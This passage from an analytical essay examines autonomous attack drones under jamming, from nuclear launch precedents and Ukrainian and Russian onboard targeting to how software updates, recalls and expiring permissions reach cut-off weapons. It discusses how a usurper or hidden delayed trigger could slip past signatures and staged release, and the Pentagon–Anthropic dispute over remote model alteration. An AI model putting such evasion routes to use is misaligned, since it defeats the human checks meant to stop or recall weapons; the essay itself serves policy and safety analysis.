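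Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for urgent defence. Five seconds could help an operator who is watching a screen. If the link is down, the rule must mean either that the weapon may not attack or that it attacks after a five-second countdown no one can see, and any such law would need to specify which.

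### Nuclear weapons and the problem of silence

Nuclear forces have faced a harder version of this choice since the 1950s. Their designers want weapons that always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. These aims conflict when contact is lost. If a weapon needs a code from the capital, a rogue crew can't fire it, but an enemy who destroys the capital may also disable the weapon. A crew that can fire without a code could still use the weapon after such an attack, but safety then depends on the crew.

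The United States has put different controls on different nuclear weapons. In the 1960s it began fitting coded locks, called permissive action links, to nuclear weapons in Europe, where a crew might lose them to an enemy or an ally. Its ballistic-missile submarines had no such locks for decades, so their crews could physically have launched missiles without a code from ashore. Lyle's essay quotes another Air Force officer, Clinton Hinote, who explains that nuclear operations are highly centralised to preserve the president's freedom to choose. The president needs a working link to the forces to exercise that freedom.

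Governments have also delegated launch authority in advance. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower secretly authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack prevented them from reaching him in time. Each British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, to be opened if an attack has destroyed the government. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. According to former Soviet officials, leaders could switch it on in a crisis, and if it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the General Staff, authority passed to a few officers in a bunker. All three arrangements made loss of contact part of the condition for acting but left the final decision to a person, even Perimeter, which came closest to a lost-link rule for machines.

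The Soviet submarine B-59 shows how easily that step can fail. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had told Moscow what the explosions would mean, but Soviet submarine commanders later said the message never reached them. B-59 was out of contact with Moscow, and the air inside was extremely hot and foul.

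Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team on board B-59, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. After consulting the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, Savitsky surfaced instead. Other Soviet submariners have disputed parts of Orlov's account and disagree about what their orders allowed. It is not certain how close the submarine came to firing.

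If Orlov was right, the submarine's isolation created the danger, and the officers contained it because they could argue, notice that the explosions had not sunk them, and surface to look. A machine programmed to return fire might have counted the depth charges as an attack. One barred from firing until it received a code would have been safer that day, but useless if war had actually begun.

Nuclear practice is only a partial guide to drones. One mistaken nuclear launch could start a catastrophe, so governments go to great lengths to prevent it, including using crews in which no one can launch alone. An army with 100,000 attack drones can't assign each one an officer like Arkhipov to veto its attacks, and it will tolerate individual errors that no nuclear force would. The 2023 directive makes this tolerance explicit by calling for an acceptable level of unintended attacks rather than the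 lowest possible level, since a weapon could reach the lowest by never attacking.

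## How far jamming has moved target selection onto the weapon

The rules for lost links matter only if a weapon can do something useful alone. Drones in Ukraine have gained that ability one function at a time. Onboard targeting means that a weapon's own computer recognises, selects or tracks a target. Many drones use it to finish an attack that a pilot has begun, and a few now use it to decide what to hit.

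### Four jobs that engineers have moved on board

Each of these jobs makes up for the loss of a different link, and each leaves people with different choices.

| What the drone does itself | What it can do without | What a person still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks a marked target until impact | Video and control during the last stretch | The individual target |
| Navigates by camera | Satellite navigation | The destination, and usually the target |
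| Recognises a class of target | A clear video picture | Which of the recognised objects to attack |
| Selects a target without an operator | All contact after launch | The area and the class of target |

Chivers describes terminal tracking in The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes a module called Underdog for FPV (first-person-view) drones, which pilots fly using live video in goggles. The pilot flies the drone almost all the way to the target, places a cursor over a vehicle or building and selects "pixel lock". The software then steers towards that object on its own. In a demonstration in summer 2025, the driver of an SUV tried for half an hour to shake off the drone and failed, although the test was easy, with one vehicle in open fields in daylight. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, makes a similar module, the TFL-1.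 In July 2026, Ukraine approved an FPV drone with this module for military use, according to 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026) ("A Ukrainian FPV drone with AI has learned to attack even after losing its link").

Early Underdog modules could track a target over the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the range had grown to 2,000 metres. At 110 km/h, that increases the time a drone can fly alone from about 13 seconds to about 65. Drones need the extra range because a jammer beside the target cuts the link before they arrive. If the jamming reaches 1 km from a tank, the pilot has to lock on from farther away than that, so 400 metres is too short. If it reaches 5 km, the pilot may lose the drone before seeing the tank, and the drone can then complete the attack only if it finds the tank itself. Stronger jamming therefore creates demand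 for drones that can select targets as well as track them.

Drones can navigate by camera instead of by satellite signals. Vermeer, an American company, sells a one-pound box that compares the view from its cameras with a three-dimensional map of the terrain to work out where the drone is. The box doesn't use radio signals, so a jammer can't affect it, though fog or snow might. A drone that navigates this way doesn't have to choose its own target. In June 2025, Ukraine hid drones in trucks and launched them at Russian airbases. 24 Канал reported that some lost their signal, continued along programmed routes and struck the targets people had assigned them.

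Recognition means the software can pick out a class of object, such as a truck or a bunker. The Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, draws bright green squares around possible targets in the pilot's video, often before the pilot has noticed them. The pilot still decides whether to attack. But once a designer has built this software, little more is needed to let the drone attack one of those objects without the pilot's approval.

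The Ukrainian company X-Drone has moved target selection onto the weapon for some targets. Its software guides a long-range drone to an area such as a port, then finds and strikes a warship or a fuel tank. The company has also developed quadcopters that its founder says can attack soldiers with or without a person involved. A remote pilot can abort an attack the software has chosen, but only while the link works. The founder said the drones could hunt alone if communications failed, although Chivers found it unclear whether any had done so.

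### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone flying towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city about 14 km from the front, crashed into a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that Russia produces in large numbers. It flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. Ukrainian investigators concluded that no human pilot had been flying it, according to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026).

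A forensic team, drone experts and Ukrainian commanders based that conclusion on wreckage from this attack and others in the city. The Molniyas had video cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. They also carried the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. Nvidia doesn't sell it in Russia, but resellers offer it widely.

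The missing antenna proves little by itself. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) points out that a drone can fly to programmed coordinates on an old-fashioned autopilot, without a radio or such a computer. The stored data are stronger evidence. They were unencrypted, so the investigators could read terrain images that the drone could match against its camera view to stay on course, and code that showed which kinds of object the Russians had trained the software to attack.

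From this the investigators inferred that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to one particular petrol station and that, once it was close, the software was supposed to pick the exact target, most likely a propane tank. People had therefore chosen the place and the type of object before launch, and left the software to choose which object to hit.

What the software did on this flight is less certain. The drone failed to get round an apartment building, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that it never reached its intended target. The code shows what the software could attack, but not whether it had recognised a tank before the crash. No public evidence suggests that it classified the three victims as targets. They died because the drone flew into a wall, so a ban on machines that select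 people as targets would not have saved them. A drone with fixed coordinates might have crashed in the same way.

The public evidence also comes partly from other drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the New York Times article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were Jetson Orins. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the unencrypted modules came both from this attack and from intact test drones. Nvidia is an outside source for the type of computer, but the account of the code rests on Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with Russia.

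Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that in a few years "we will be living in a 'Terminator' movie". Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called the drone a preprogrammed tool that its makers had trained in virtual reality to track specific objects. Kushnikov's description fits the evidence better, because people had set both the destination and the type of target.

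The strike was part of a longer series of tests. Russia had been flying AI-guided Molniyas since May, after several months of trials with another drone, the V2U. On 3 July, Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian adviser, reported that a Molniya with a camera, a computer and no control antenna had hit a Ukrainian facility. The same day, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that such drones were already common over the city. The city's acting mayor said that Russian drones of all kinds hit petrol stations there 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July. Air-defence officials said the autonomous tests had concentrated on pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, but they didn't know why. One possible reason is that a propane tank is an easy object for a first test, because it is large, doesn't move and looks much the same everywhere.

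Ukraine may have gone further two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer said that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. The drones reportedly killed two Russian soldiers, and the manufacturer described the test as a one-off. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates it to around mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed. If the report is accurate, people chose only the area, not even the class of target. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine is now testing self-targeting systems in Russian-occupied Crimea, and Meduza found no reports of deaths from those attacks.

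### Hit rates and who measured them

An attack near the Russian border in 2025 shows why pilots want onboard guidance. A Ukrainian pilot had sent two ordinary quadcopters against a Russian drone team in warehouses at the village of Borysivka, but Russian jammers stopped both. A second pilot, Lipa, then used a Bumblebee, a drone with onboard guidance. He and his navigator chose a building, locked the drone onto it and released the controls. The drone lost contact as it descended but still hit the outer wall. Nobody could tell whether it had hurt anyone inside, but Lipa expected the Russians to move.

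The best-known figure for the Bumblebee is a direct-hit rate of over 70%. It comes from a sales pamphlet (DroneXL, 2026), and the manufacturer had an interest in reporting a high number. The manufacturer also chose some of Ukraine's best-run units to fly the drone, and those units save it for important missions. The hit rate may therefore reflect the crews as much as the software.

Reports from the Russian side are more convincing about the drones' resistance to jamming, because the sources had no reason to promote an American product. Russian soldiers near Kupiansk and Kharkiv said that the drones flew smoothly through jamming and that only shooting them down worked reliably. A Russian manufacturer took apart a captured one and concluded that it could operate in "total radio silence". Neither the soldiers nor the manufacturer measured a hit rate.

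The CSIS estimate of a rise from 10–20% to 70–80% is still the closest thing to a comparison with and without onboard help. DroneXL (2025) reports that The Fourth Law's modules cost only $70 and increase the number of successful strikes. Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister, claimed a hit rate of up to 95% for Merops, an AI-guided drone from Schmidt's operation that intercepts Russian Shahed drones. That figure comes from a government and is for an easier task, since the sky contains few objects that software could confuse with a Shahed. A fair test would send the same crews against the same targets with the software switched on and off at random.

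Technicians in the Khartia Brigade, which flies Bumblebees, said that AI-guided weapons tend to be less accurate than those under skilled human control. This can be true even if the software greatly raises the hit rate. Suppose a skilled pilot hits 90% of the time when the link holds until impact and never hits when it fails, while the software hits 75% of the time after a lock. If q is the chance that the link holds, then the hit rates are

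- pilot alone: 0.9q
- pilot, with software that takes over if the link fails: 0.9q + 0.75(1 − q)

Under heavy jamming, with q = 0.2, the pilot alone hits 18% of the time and the combination hits 78%, close to the CSIS figures. With a reliable link, at q = 0.95, the rates are about 86% and 89%. On these assumptions, nearly all the benefit of terminal tracking comes when the link is lost. Using the software from the start would beat the pilot alone only if the link held less than about 83% of the time (0.75/0.9). The calculation also assumes that the pilot can always mark the target before losing contact, which becomes harder as jammers reach farther out.

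### Russian drones that read the ground

Russia's long-range Geran drones counter jamming in more than one way. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that some Geran-2s carry Jetson Orin computers that can recognise a target and redirect the drone towards it. Newer Gerans have cameras that help them navigate by the ground below, according to Stanovych (2026), in *Russia’s newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*. Russia is also studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field, which would work in darkness and cloud.

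A Geran that navigates by camera still flies to the target a planner chose. The camera protects it from satellite jamming and reduces the need for human control, but need not give it any choice of target. Russia has fitted other Gerans with mesh modems for the opposite purpose, to keep an operator in control.

Defenders can also interfere with cameras. An adviser to Ukraine's president warned in October that if camera-guided drones attacked in large numbers at night, the country might have to turn off lights, starting with those on roads and highways. This would deprive the software of landmarks but also make driving harder.

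Better radio equipment can beat jamming without changing who selects the target. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and that researchers attribute this to improved satellite navigation. The bombs still fall on coordinates a person has chosen.

### Most drones still have pilots

Self-targeting drones get much more attention than their numbers justify. At the end of 2025, The New York Times reported that drones under full human control were far more common than semi-autonomous ones and caused most battlefield wounds. By then, NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules, and X-Drone more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons. Ukraine was making up to 200,000 FPV drones a month, so the two companies' combined deliveries equalled about 12 days of production. Other firms sell similar equipment, so the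 true total is higher, but the force is still far from mostly autonomous.

Reports from 2026 agree that drones in Ukraine still relied on human operators. In June, Valle (2026) wrote in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming is driving the emergence of AI drones in Ukraine") that people still flew the drones by hand until neural networks took over for the last stretch, and that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable militarily. In August, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that operators still made the final choice of target. Russian claims of full autonomy need similar caution. A drone maker at a Russian forum in 2025 presented a ground robot that carries several FPV drones, but the Snake Island Institute judged that operators still mainly controlled both sides' systems, though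 decisions were gradually moving on board.

Fibre-optic cable solves the jamming problem without removing the pilot. The drone unwinds a thin cable as it flies, which carries commands to the drone and video back to the pilot, so the drone doesn't need to transmit anything an enemy could detect. The pilot can watch the target until impact and steer the drone away if a civilian appears. A pilot who has lost the link to a drone using terminal tracking can't do that.

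The spool of fibre-optic cable leaves a drone with less capacity for explosives or batteries, and the cable can break or snag on trees or buildings. Each drone also needs a pilot for its whole flight. Cable therefore suits a deliberate attack at fairly short range better than a mass attack or a flight of several hundred kilometres. Even so, its widespread use shows that an army can keep human control over some attacks despite jamming.

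### Jamming, pilots, speed and cost

Jamming is the clearest reason for terminal tracking. Nazar Bigun, who co-founded NORDA, began working on it after pilots told him that fewer of their drones were getting through, and jammers were among their worst problems. But some drones would need terminal tracking even without jammers, because links also fail for other reasons. Hills and the curve of the Earth block radio signals as a drone descends. The Hornet, a strike drone that connects through Starlink, can lose its signal in a sharp turn or a steep dive, according to Zhluktenko.

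Jamming of satellite navigation similarly explains most of the interest in camera navigation. Vermeer's founder, Brian Streem, came to Ukraine after Russia had made GPS unusable over the front and its own western territory. Jamming also helps explain why X-Drone taught its software to recognise oil tanks. A drone that flies 500 km and arrives slightly off course has wasted its mission, its founder said. The software corrected this navigation error by taking over part of the choice of target. It didn't replace a pilot, since many such drones had flown to fixed coordinates.

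The Molniyas are harder to explain by jamming alone. By 2026 Russia could already steer this model through mesh modems that Ukraine struggled to jam. Removing the radio made jamming impossible, as dev.ua points out, but it also had two advantages that don't depend on jamming. Conventional drone detectors pick up radio transmissions and may give no warning of a drone that sends none, according to Zakharchenko. An autonomous drone also needs no pilot near the front, where Kramer reports that drone pilots have become prime targets.

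Pilots can also escape that danger by working from farther away. A Khartia team in Kyiv flew a Bumblebee over the internet against a Russian van roughly 300 miles away. This keeps a person in charge of the attack but adds a long communications chain that an enemy or a supplier could cut. Autonomy also protects the pilot, and it doesn't depend on that chain.

The shortage of pilots is a separate reason to automate. A short-range attack drone often takes more than 20 minutes to reach its target, so a pilot who flies one at a time can make at most three attacks an hour. When many Russian soldiers advance together, some escape between strikes. Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, lets one pilot send dozens of drones to wait near a target. If ten are waiting and each attack takes two minutes, the pilot can make all ten attacks in 20 minutes. But Pasika finds each drone's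 position from radio signals, and in training, pilots flew the attacks by hand. This kind of automation saves pilots' time but makes the force more dependent on radio.

Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics said that autonomy is needed both to resist jamming and to let one operator handle more drones. Ukraine especially values the second benefit because it has fewer soldiers than Russia. Better software also reduces the skill each operator needs. Khartia's chief technical consultant said that the Bumblebee at first required a professional pilot but could now fly "with a newbie".

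Low cost makes adoption easier. If a $500 drone hits 15% of the time, the army spends about $3,300 on drones per hit. Adding a $70 module that raised the hit rate to 75% would cut that to $760. The module would pay for itself at a hit rate just over 17%, so an army could reasonably buy it even where jamming was light. The Fourth Law and the camera maker Odd Systems teamed up in December 2026 to scale up production of autonomy systems, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026).

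Jamming therefore accounts for most of the shift to onboard tracking and navigation, but probably for a smaller part of the shift to onboard target selection. If fibre or better radios solved the jamming problem, an army that had bought tracking modules to defeat jammers could switch them off, but one that relied on two people to launch 50 self-targeting drones at once would need 48 more pilots to go back to flying each one by hand.

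## What still passes through a broken network: orders, software updates and recalls

Courier drones and brief radio contacts can still carry files between the isolated parts of a broken network, so whether a message gets through depends largely on how soon it has to arrive. This is equally true for a lawful commander and for someone who has seized headquarters.

### How soon each message has to arrive

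Live control is the most urgent traffic. An operator steering a drone by video must send commands several times a second and see the results, so a gap of a few seconds can ruin an attack. A task order, such as an instruction to patrol a stretch of coast, can arrive minutes or hours before the task begins, and the platform may then need nothing more from headquarters until it has finished.

New software can usually wait longer. An update may replace the program that flies the machine, or only its model weights. These are the numbers a neural network learns in training, and they determine how it responds to what the camera sees. The sender normally wants the update in place before some future battle, so a day's delay makes little difference.

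A recall is an order that stops or turns back a weapon already sent. It has to arrive before impact, which may be hours away for a slow boat and seconds away for a missile.

### One contact every six hours

Suppose each platform makes brief contact with the network at random, on average once in six hours. If a message is waiting for it, the chance that the platform has collected the message within T hours is

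1 − e^(−T/6)

| Message | Must arrive within | Platforms reached in time |
|---|---|---|
| Live steering | Under a second, repeatedly | Almost none |
| Recall of a weapon about to strike | 1 minute | 0.3% |
| Order to attack a launcher that will soon move | 20 minutes | 5% |
| Order for tomorrow's patrol | 12 hours | 86% |
| Software update | 24 hours | 98% |

Intermittent links therefore prevent a usurper from flying the machines and a commander from stopping them quickly, but they hardly delay either of them in changing the software. For a recall to reach 98% of platforms within a minute, each platform would have to make contact every 15 seconds on average, which is close to a live link.

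In a force of 1,000, about 18 platforms would still lack the update after a day. A usurper could do without them, but if the message were a ceasefire, those 18 might keep attacking. The last of the 1,000 would make contact after about 45 hours on average.

### Short contacts, long blackouts and depots

These figures assume that all platforms have the same average gap between contacts, that their contacts are independent, that each contact is long enough to deliver the whole message, and that platforms install updates as soon as they receive them.

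A large file may take more than one contact to send. In one scenario in *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, a drone swarm has a 256-kilobit-per-second link that works for minutes in each hour. At that speed, a 10-megabyte model takes just over five minutes to send. If each platform needs three contacts to download a file, 76% of platforms have all of it after one day and nearly 99% after two.

The poorest links are too slow for updates. The same paper describes ground sensors that receive data at rates measured in bits per second. At 100 bits per second, the model would take more than nine days of continuous contact to send. Even a recall would be slow if it carried a digital signature designed to resist quantum computers. One such signature is 3,309 bytes long and would take over four minutes to send, compared with about five seconds for an older 64-byte type.

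Long blackouts change the result more. The paper gives typical gaps in contact of hours to days for maritime patrol craft and days to weeks for ground sensors. If jamming isolates a fifth of a force for a week while the rest still make contact every six hours, an update reaches 79% of the force within a day, and nearly all the others within a day of the blackout ending. But if one blackout covers the whole force, no unit receives the update until it ends. A usurper could allow for this by sending the update early and setting it to take effect weeks later.

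An army can slow updates deliberately by installing them only at a depot. If every machine visits once in 30 days, with the visits spread evenly, about 3% have the update after a day, 23% after a week and all of them after 30 days. The delay gives inspectors more time to find a fault, but a machine may also wait a month for a repair.

Small attack drones seldom last long enough to receive an update in the field. A drone that flies for 40 minutes has roughly one chance in ten of connecting to the network before it crashes or strikes. Its software has to be in place at launch, so factories and workshops install the updates, out of reach of battlefield jamming. An army that uses hundreds of thousands of drones replaces most of its stock within weeks or months, and each new batch can carry different software.

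### Stuxnet and the CrowdStrike update

Stuxnet, a malicious program, probably damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium-enrichment plant, even though the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, suggested that staff could have carried the program in without knowing it, and that it could have taken months to arrive. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the number installed at the peak. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but couldn't rule out poor manufacturing.

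The months of delay mattered little, because the program needed no direction once it was inside. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) argues that people who emphasise air gaps (physical separation from other networks) misunderstand the attack. A platform that makes radio contact four times a day is far less isolated than the control systems at Natanz were.

The second case involved a genuine update and no attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty file that made Windows computers crash. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Computers that didn't connect during those 78 minutes were not affected.

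Poor links would therefore have protected a military fleet from this fault. If platforms had connected once every six hours on average, only about 19% would have collected the file before CrowdStrike withdrew it. But this protection depends on the fault appearing immediately. If the file had worked normally for a month and then failed, CrowdStrike would have had no reason to withdraw it that morning, and the share of platforms with the file would have passed 98% the next day.

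The computers took much less time to crash than to repair. Withdrawing the file protected machines that hadn't received it, but did nothing for those that had already crashed. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported that the recommended fix had to be applied to each computer by hand unless an organisation's administrators could automate it. An office can send a technician to each desk, but an army may have no way of reaching a drone that has stopped accepting messages.

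### How military machines receive new software

Armies want faster updates because their enemies keep adapting. Ukraine's onboard recognition models need continuous updates with battlefield data as Russian forces get better at evading detection, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Ukraine's military can let companies train models on its data inside a protected environment. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reports that the military considers faster innovation essential to survival. The American contractor Booz Allen argues in *AI Insights* that the usefulness of autonomous platforms will be limited by the military's ability to send them frequent, immediate updates. Booz Allen sells technology services and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the Ukrainian experience supports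 it.

Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) explains that Aegis, the combat system on many US Navy warships, once needed a full software update, with weeks or months of certification and testing, before it could learn from new radar data. Now the Navy sends mission data to a Lockheed centre, where specialists use AI to produce new weights files that help the radar separate real threats from false alarms. This takes hours or days, because the certified software underneath stays the same and much of the testing is automatic. Lockheed and the Navy want to move the data processing onto the ship, which would also let a ship update itself when it is cut off from the network.

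CrowdStrike also sent some updates by a faster route. It released its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The file that caused the crashes was a small data update that skipped those stages, and a bug in the automatic checker let it through. The crashes show that a data file can disable a machine even if nobody touches the certified program, so the checks on the data need to be as good as those on the program. They don't show that Lockheed's tests are weak.

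The Swedish company Scaleout, which has worked with the Swedish Air Force, keeps more of the process near the front. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, describes in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* how a cut-off machine keeps using its last approved model. Software picks out the images most likely to improve that model, and a person labels them. A computer on the ground retrains the model and tests it against a benchmark. The new version can run beside the old one, without controlling anything, before an operator approves it. Sites can then exchange changes to the model instead of sending all their video to a central computer.

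A drone can also carry an update to a swarm that has lost touch with headquarters. In *SwarmUpdate*, Geng, Givigi and colleagues (2025) imagine surveillance drones over mountains where unexpected snow has made their recognition model unreliable. A few fly back with new images. Headquarters retrains the model and sends it out on an "updater" drone. One leader from each part of the swarm flies to the updater, receives the file and takes it back to its followers. If each drone can serve ten others at once, two rounds are enough for 100 drones.

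Geng and colleagues made the update 73% smaller by retraining only part of the neural network, although this lowered its accuracy from 72.7% to 67.6%. At that ratio, a 10-megabyte file would shrink to about 2.7 megabytes and take less than a minute and a half to send over the 256-kilobit link. They tested the method only in simulation, and their drones still need short-range links to one another. A jammer over the swarm could block those links, but a jammer that cuts only the long link to headquarters would not stop the courier.

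Other examples are less well documented. Developments Today's *Software is becoming part of the weapon system* describes the Ukrainian company DevDroid sending remote updates to its ground combat robots. In the United States, a YFQ-44A combat drone switched in mid-flight from Shield AI's autonomy software to Anduril's, according to Winsome Marketing's *The US Air Force Just Treated Combat AI Like a Software Update*. If a machine already carries two programs, a short order to switch between them can change its behaviour as much as a large file would, and needs only a moment of contact.

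Encryption keys can also be sent by radio. MIT Lincoln Laboratory designed a device for the Navy's ground-robot radios that can receive new keys over the air, so technicians don't have to visit each robot to change its key. The office that issues the keys can also exclude a robot by withholding the current key, without which the robot can't decrypt the network's messages.

Most drones still need a pilot, as Steckler notes, so for now a person would usually limit what a bad update could do. An update to a tracking module might make thousands of drones miss, or swerve towards the wrong vehicle in the last seconds, but it couldn't launch them. The risk of a takeover by update will grow as armies buy machines that choose their own targets and don't need a person to start each flight.

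### Who can change or withdraw a model

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic has brought the control of updates into court. In a filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the Pentagon warned that the company could disable its technology, or alter its model's behaviour, "before or during ongoing warfighting operations". A change made beforehand is the more serious threat, because it would need no link during the battle.

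Anthropic denied that it could do this, saying it has no back door or remote "kill switch" and can supply updates only if the government and the cloud provider approve, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). The company told an appeals court in April that it can't manipulate Claude on classified military networks, WJXT's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) reported. It also pointed out that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In September the court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk, ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

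If Anthropic's description is right, nobody at the company can alter a deployed model alone. But the company also can't withdraw a model when it discovers a dangerous fault, and would have to warn the government and wait for others to install a replacement. The two approvals protect well against a rogue supplier but less well against a usurper inside the government, who would already hold one of them.

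### Signatures, staged release and loading by hand

A digital signature lets a machine check, without a connection, that an update came from an approved source and that nobody changed it on the way. In *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, technicians sign software before the mission, and each sensor verifies the signature itself. An enemy who controlled a relay could then delay or discard an update but couldn't replace it with another. But a signature doesn't show whether the update is safe. CrowdStrike released its faulty file itself, so a signature would have confirmed that the file was genuine.

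Staged release means sending an update to a small group first and watching for trouble before sending it to more. After the 2024 failure, CrowdStrike promised to do this for its data files. On an intermittent network each stage takes longer, because a machine has to connect once to collect the update and again to report how it's working. If connections average six hours apart, about 91% of a test group would do both within a day.

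Three stages might therefore add three days, which an army can probably accept if the battlefield changes only every few months. The delay would be harder to accept if the current model had begun to mistake friendly vehicles for enemy ones. Staged release also catches only faults that appear during the trial. A hidden instruction set to take effect after the trial would pass every stage, because the test group would behave normally until then.

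Loading updates by cable at a depot removes the radio path and involves more people. A usurper would need technicians at many sites to install the file, and some might refuse or ask questions. But technicians can't tell what a neural network will do by looking at its weights, and most would install a properly signed file because that's their job. Physical loading is most useful for the delay it causes, provided somebody uses that time to test the file independently.

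An army could also let its machines accept by radio any signed message that restricts what they may do, such as one that shrinks their area of operations, but require a cable and several signatures for any change that gives them more freedom. A usurper could then disarm the machines remotely but not remove their restrictions. An enemy with a stolen signing key could also disarm them, so the army would still need a way to restore the lost permissions quickly.

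### Permission that expires without renewal

None of these checks helps a commander recall a weapon that is out of contact. Authority that expires unless renewed, such as the authority decay in *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, can help, because the commander can stop the weapon by withholding the next renewal instead of getting a message through.

The difficulty is choosing how long the permission should last. Suppose each contact renews it for L hours, and contacts again come at random every six hours on average. At any moment, the share of machines with a valid permission is

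1 − e^(−L/6)

This is the same formula as for delivering a message, and the trade-off is severe. A 24-hour permission keeps 98% of the machines usable, but a machine that needs stopping may keep running for a day. A one-hour permission stops every machine within an hour of its last contact, but leaves only 15% usable at a time. Matching a one-minute recall would take a one-minute permission, which would leave 0.3% usable.

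If contacts come every ten minutes on average, a one-hour permission keeps more than 99% of the machines usable. An enemy who jams the network until the average gap is six hours would disarm about 85% of them without destroying any. Commanders would then want longer permissions, and the heaviest jamming would push them towards weapons that nobody could stop for days.

Some software regularly contacts its supplier to confirm its licence and stops working if it gets no answer. Hellander said that Scaleout's platform doesn't do this, because dependence on a remote provider can become a weakness in war. Customers can therefore keep using it through a blackout, but the company can't switch it off if someone misuses it.

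Cheap drones may lack the tamper-resistant hardware that expiry requires. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* advises giving them minimal authority from the start and requiring human approval for any consequential action. These limits would leave an attack drone of little use under jamming.

A fixed end date avoids part of the dilemma. The ground sensors in the paper shut down at the end of a 30-day mission, whether or not anyone has contacted them. A jammer can't bring that date forward, but neither can a commander who changes their mind on the second day, so a fixed date suits a weapon with a short mission better than one that waits in an area for weeks.

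Nearby soldiers could instead renew the permission by cable or very short-range radio. This would be hard to block from a distance, and a usurper at headquarters couldn't withhold the renewal from units that resisted. The paper also allows machines to vouch for one another, but it lists collusion between them as a threat. Renewal by nearby soldiers is safer, though it can't help with a drone 100 km behind enemy lines, where no soldier is present to renew the permission or refuse.

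## Cut-off weapons that run the same AI model

Regular updates keep a fleet of drones on the same version of one model, so jamming can separate the drones without making them behave differently. If every copy responds to a situation in the same way, they may all act together even though they can't communicate. On this view, a thousand disconnected copies are closer to one agent than to a thousand, and a broken network gives much less protection against a takeover than it seems to. This could be true of only some decisions, depending on how strongly the copies' choices are correlated.

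### How many independent systems a fleet contains

Suppose each drone in a fleet misidentifies a target with probability p. The correlation between two drones' errors, ρ, compares how often both are wrong on the same occasion with how often that would happen by chance:

ρ = (P(both wrong) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

It is 0 if an error by one drone makes an error by the other no more likely, and 1 if the two are always right or wrong together. If every pair in a fleet of N drones has the same correlation, the effective number of independent systems is

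N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

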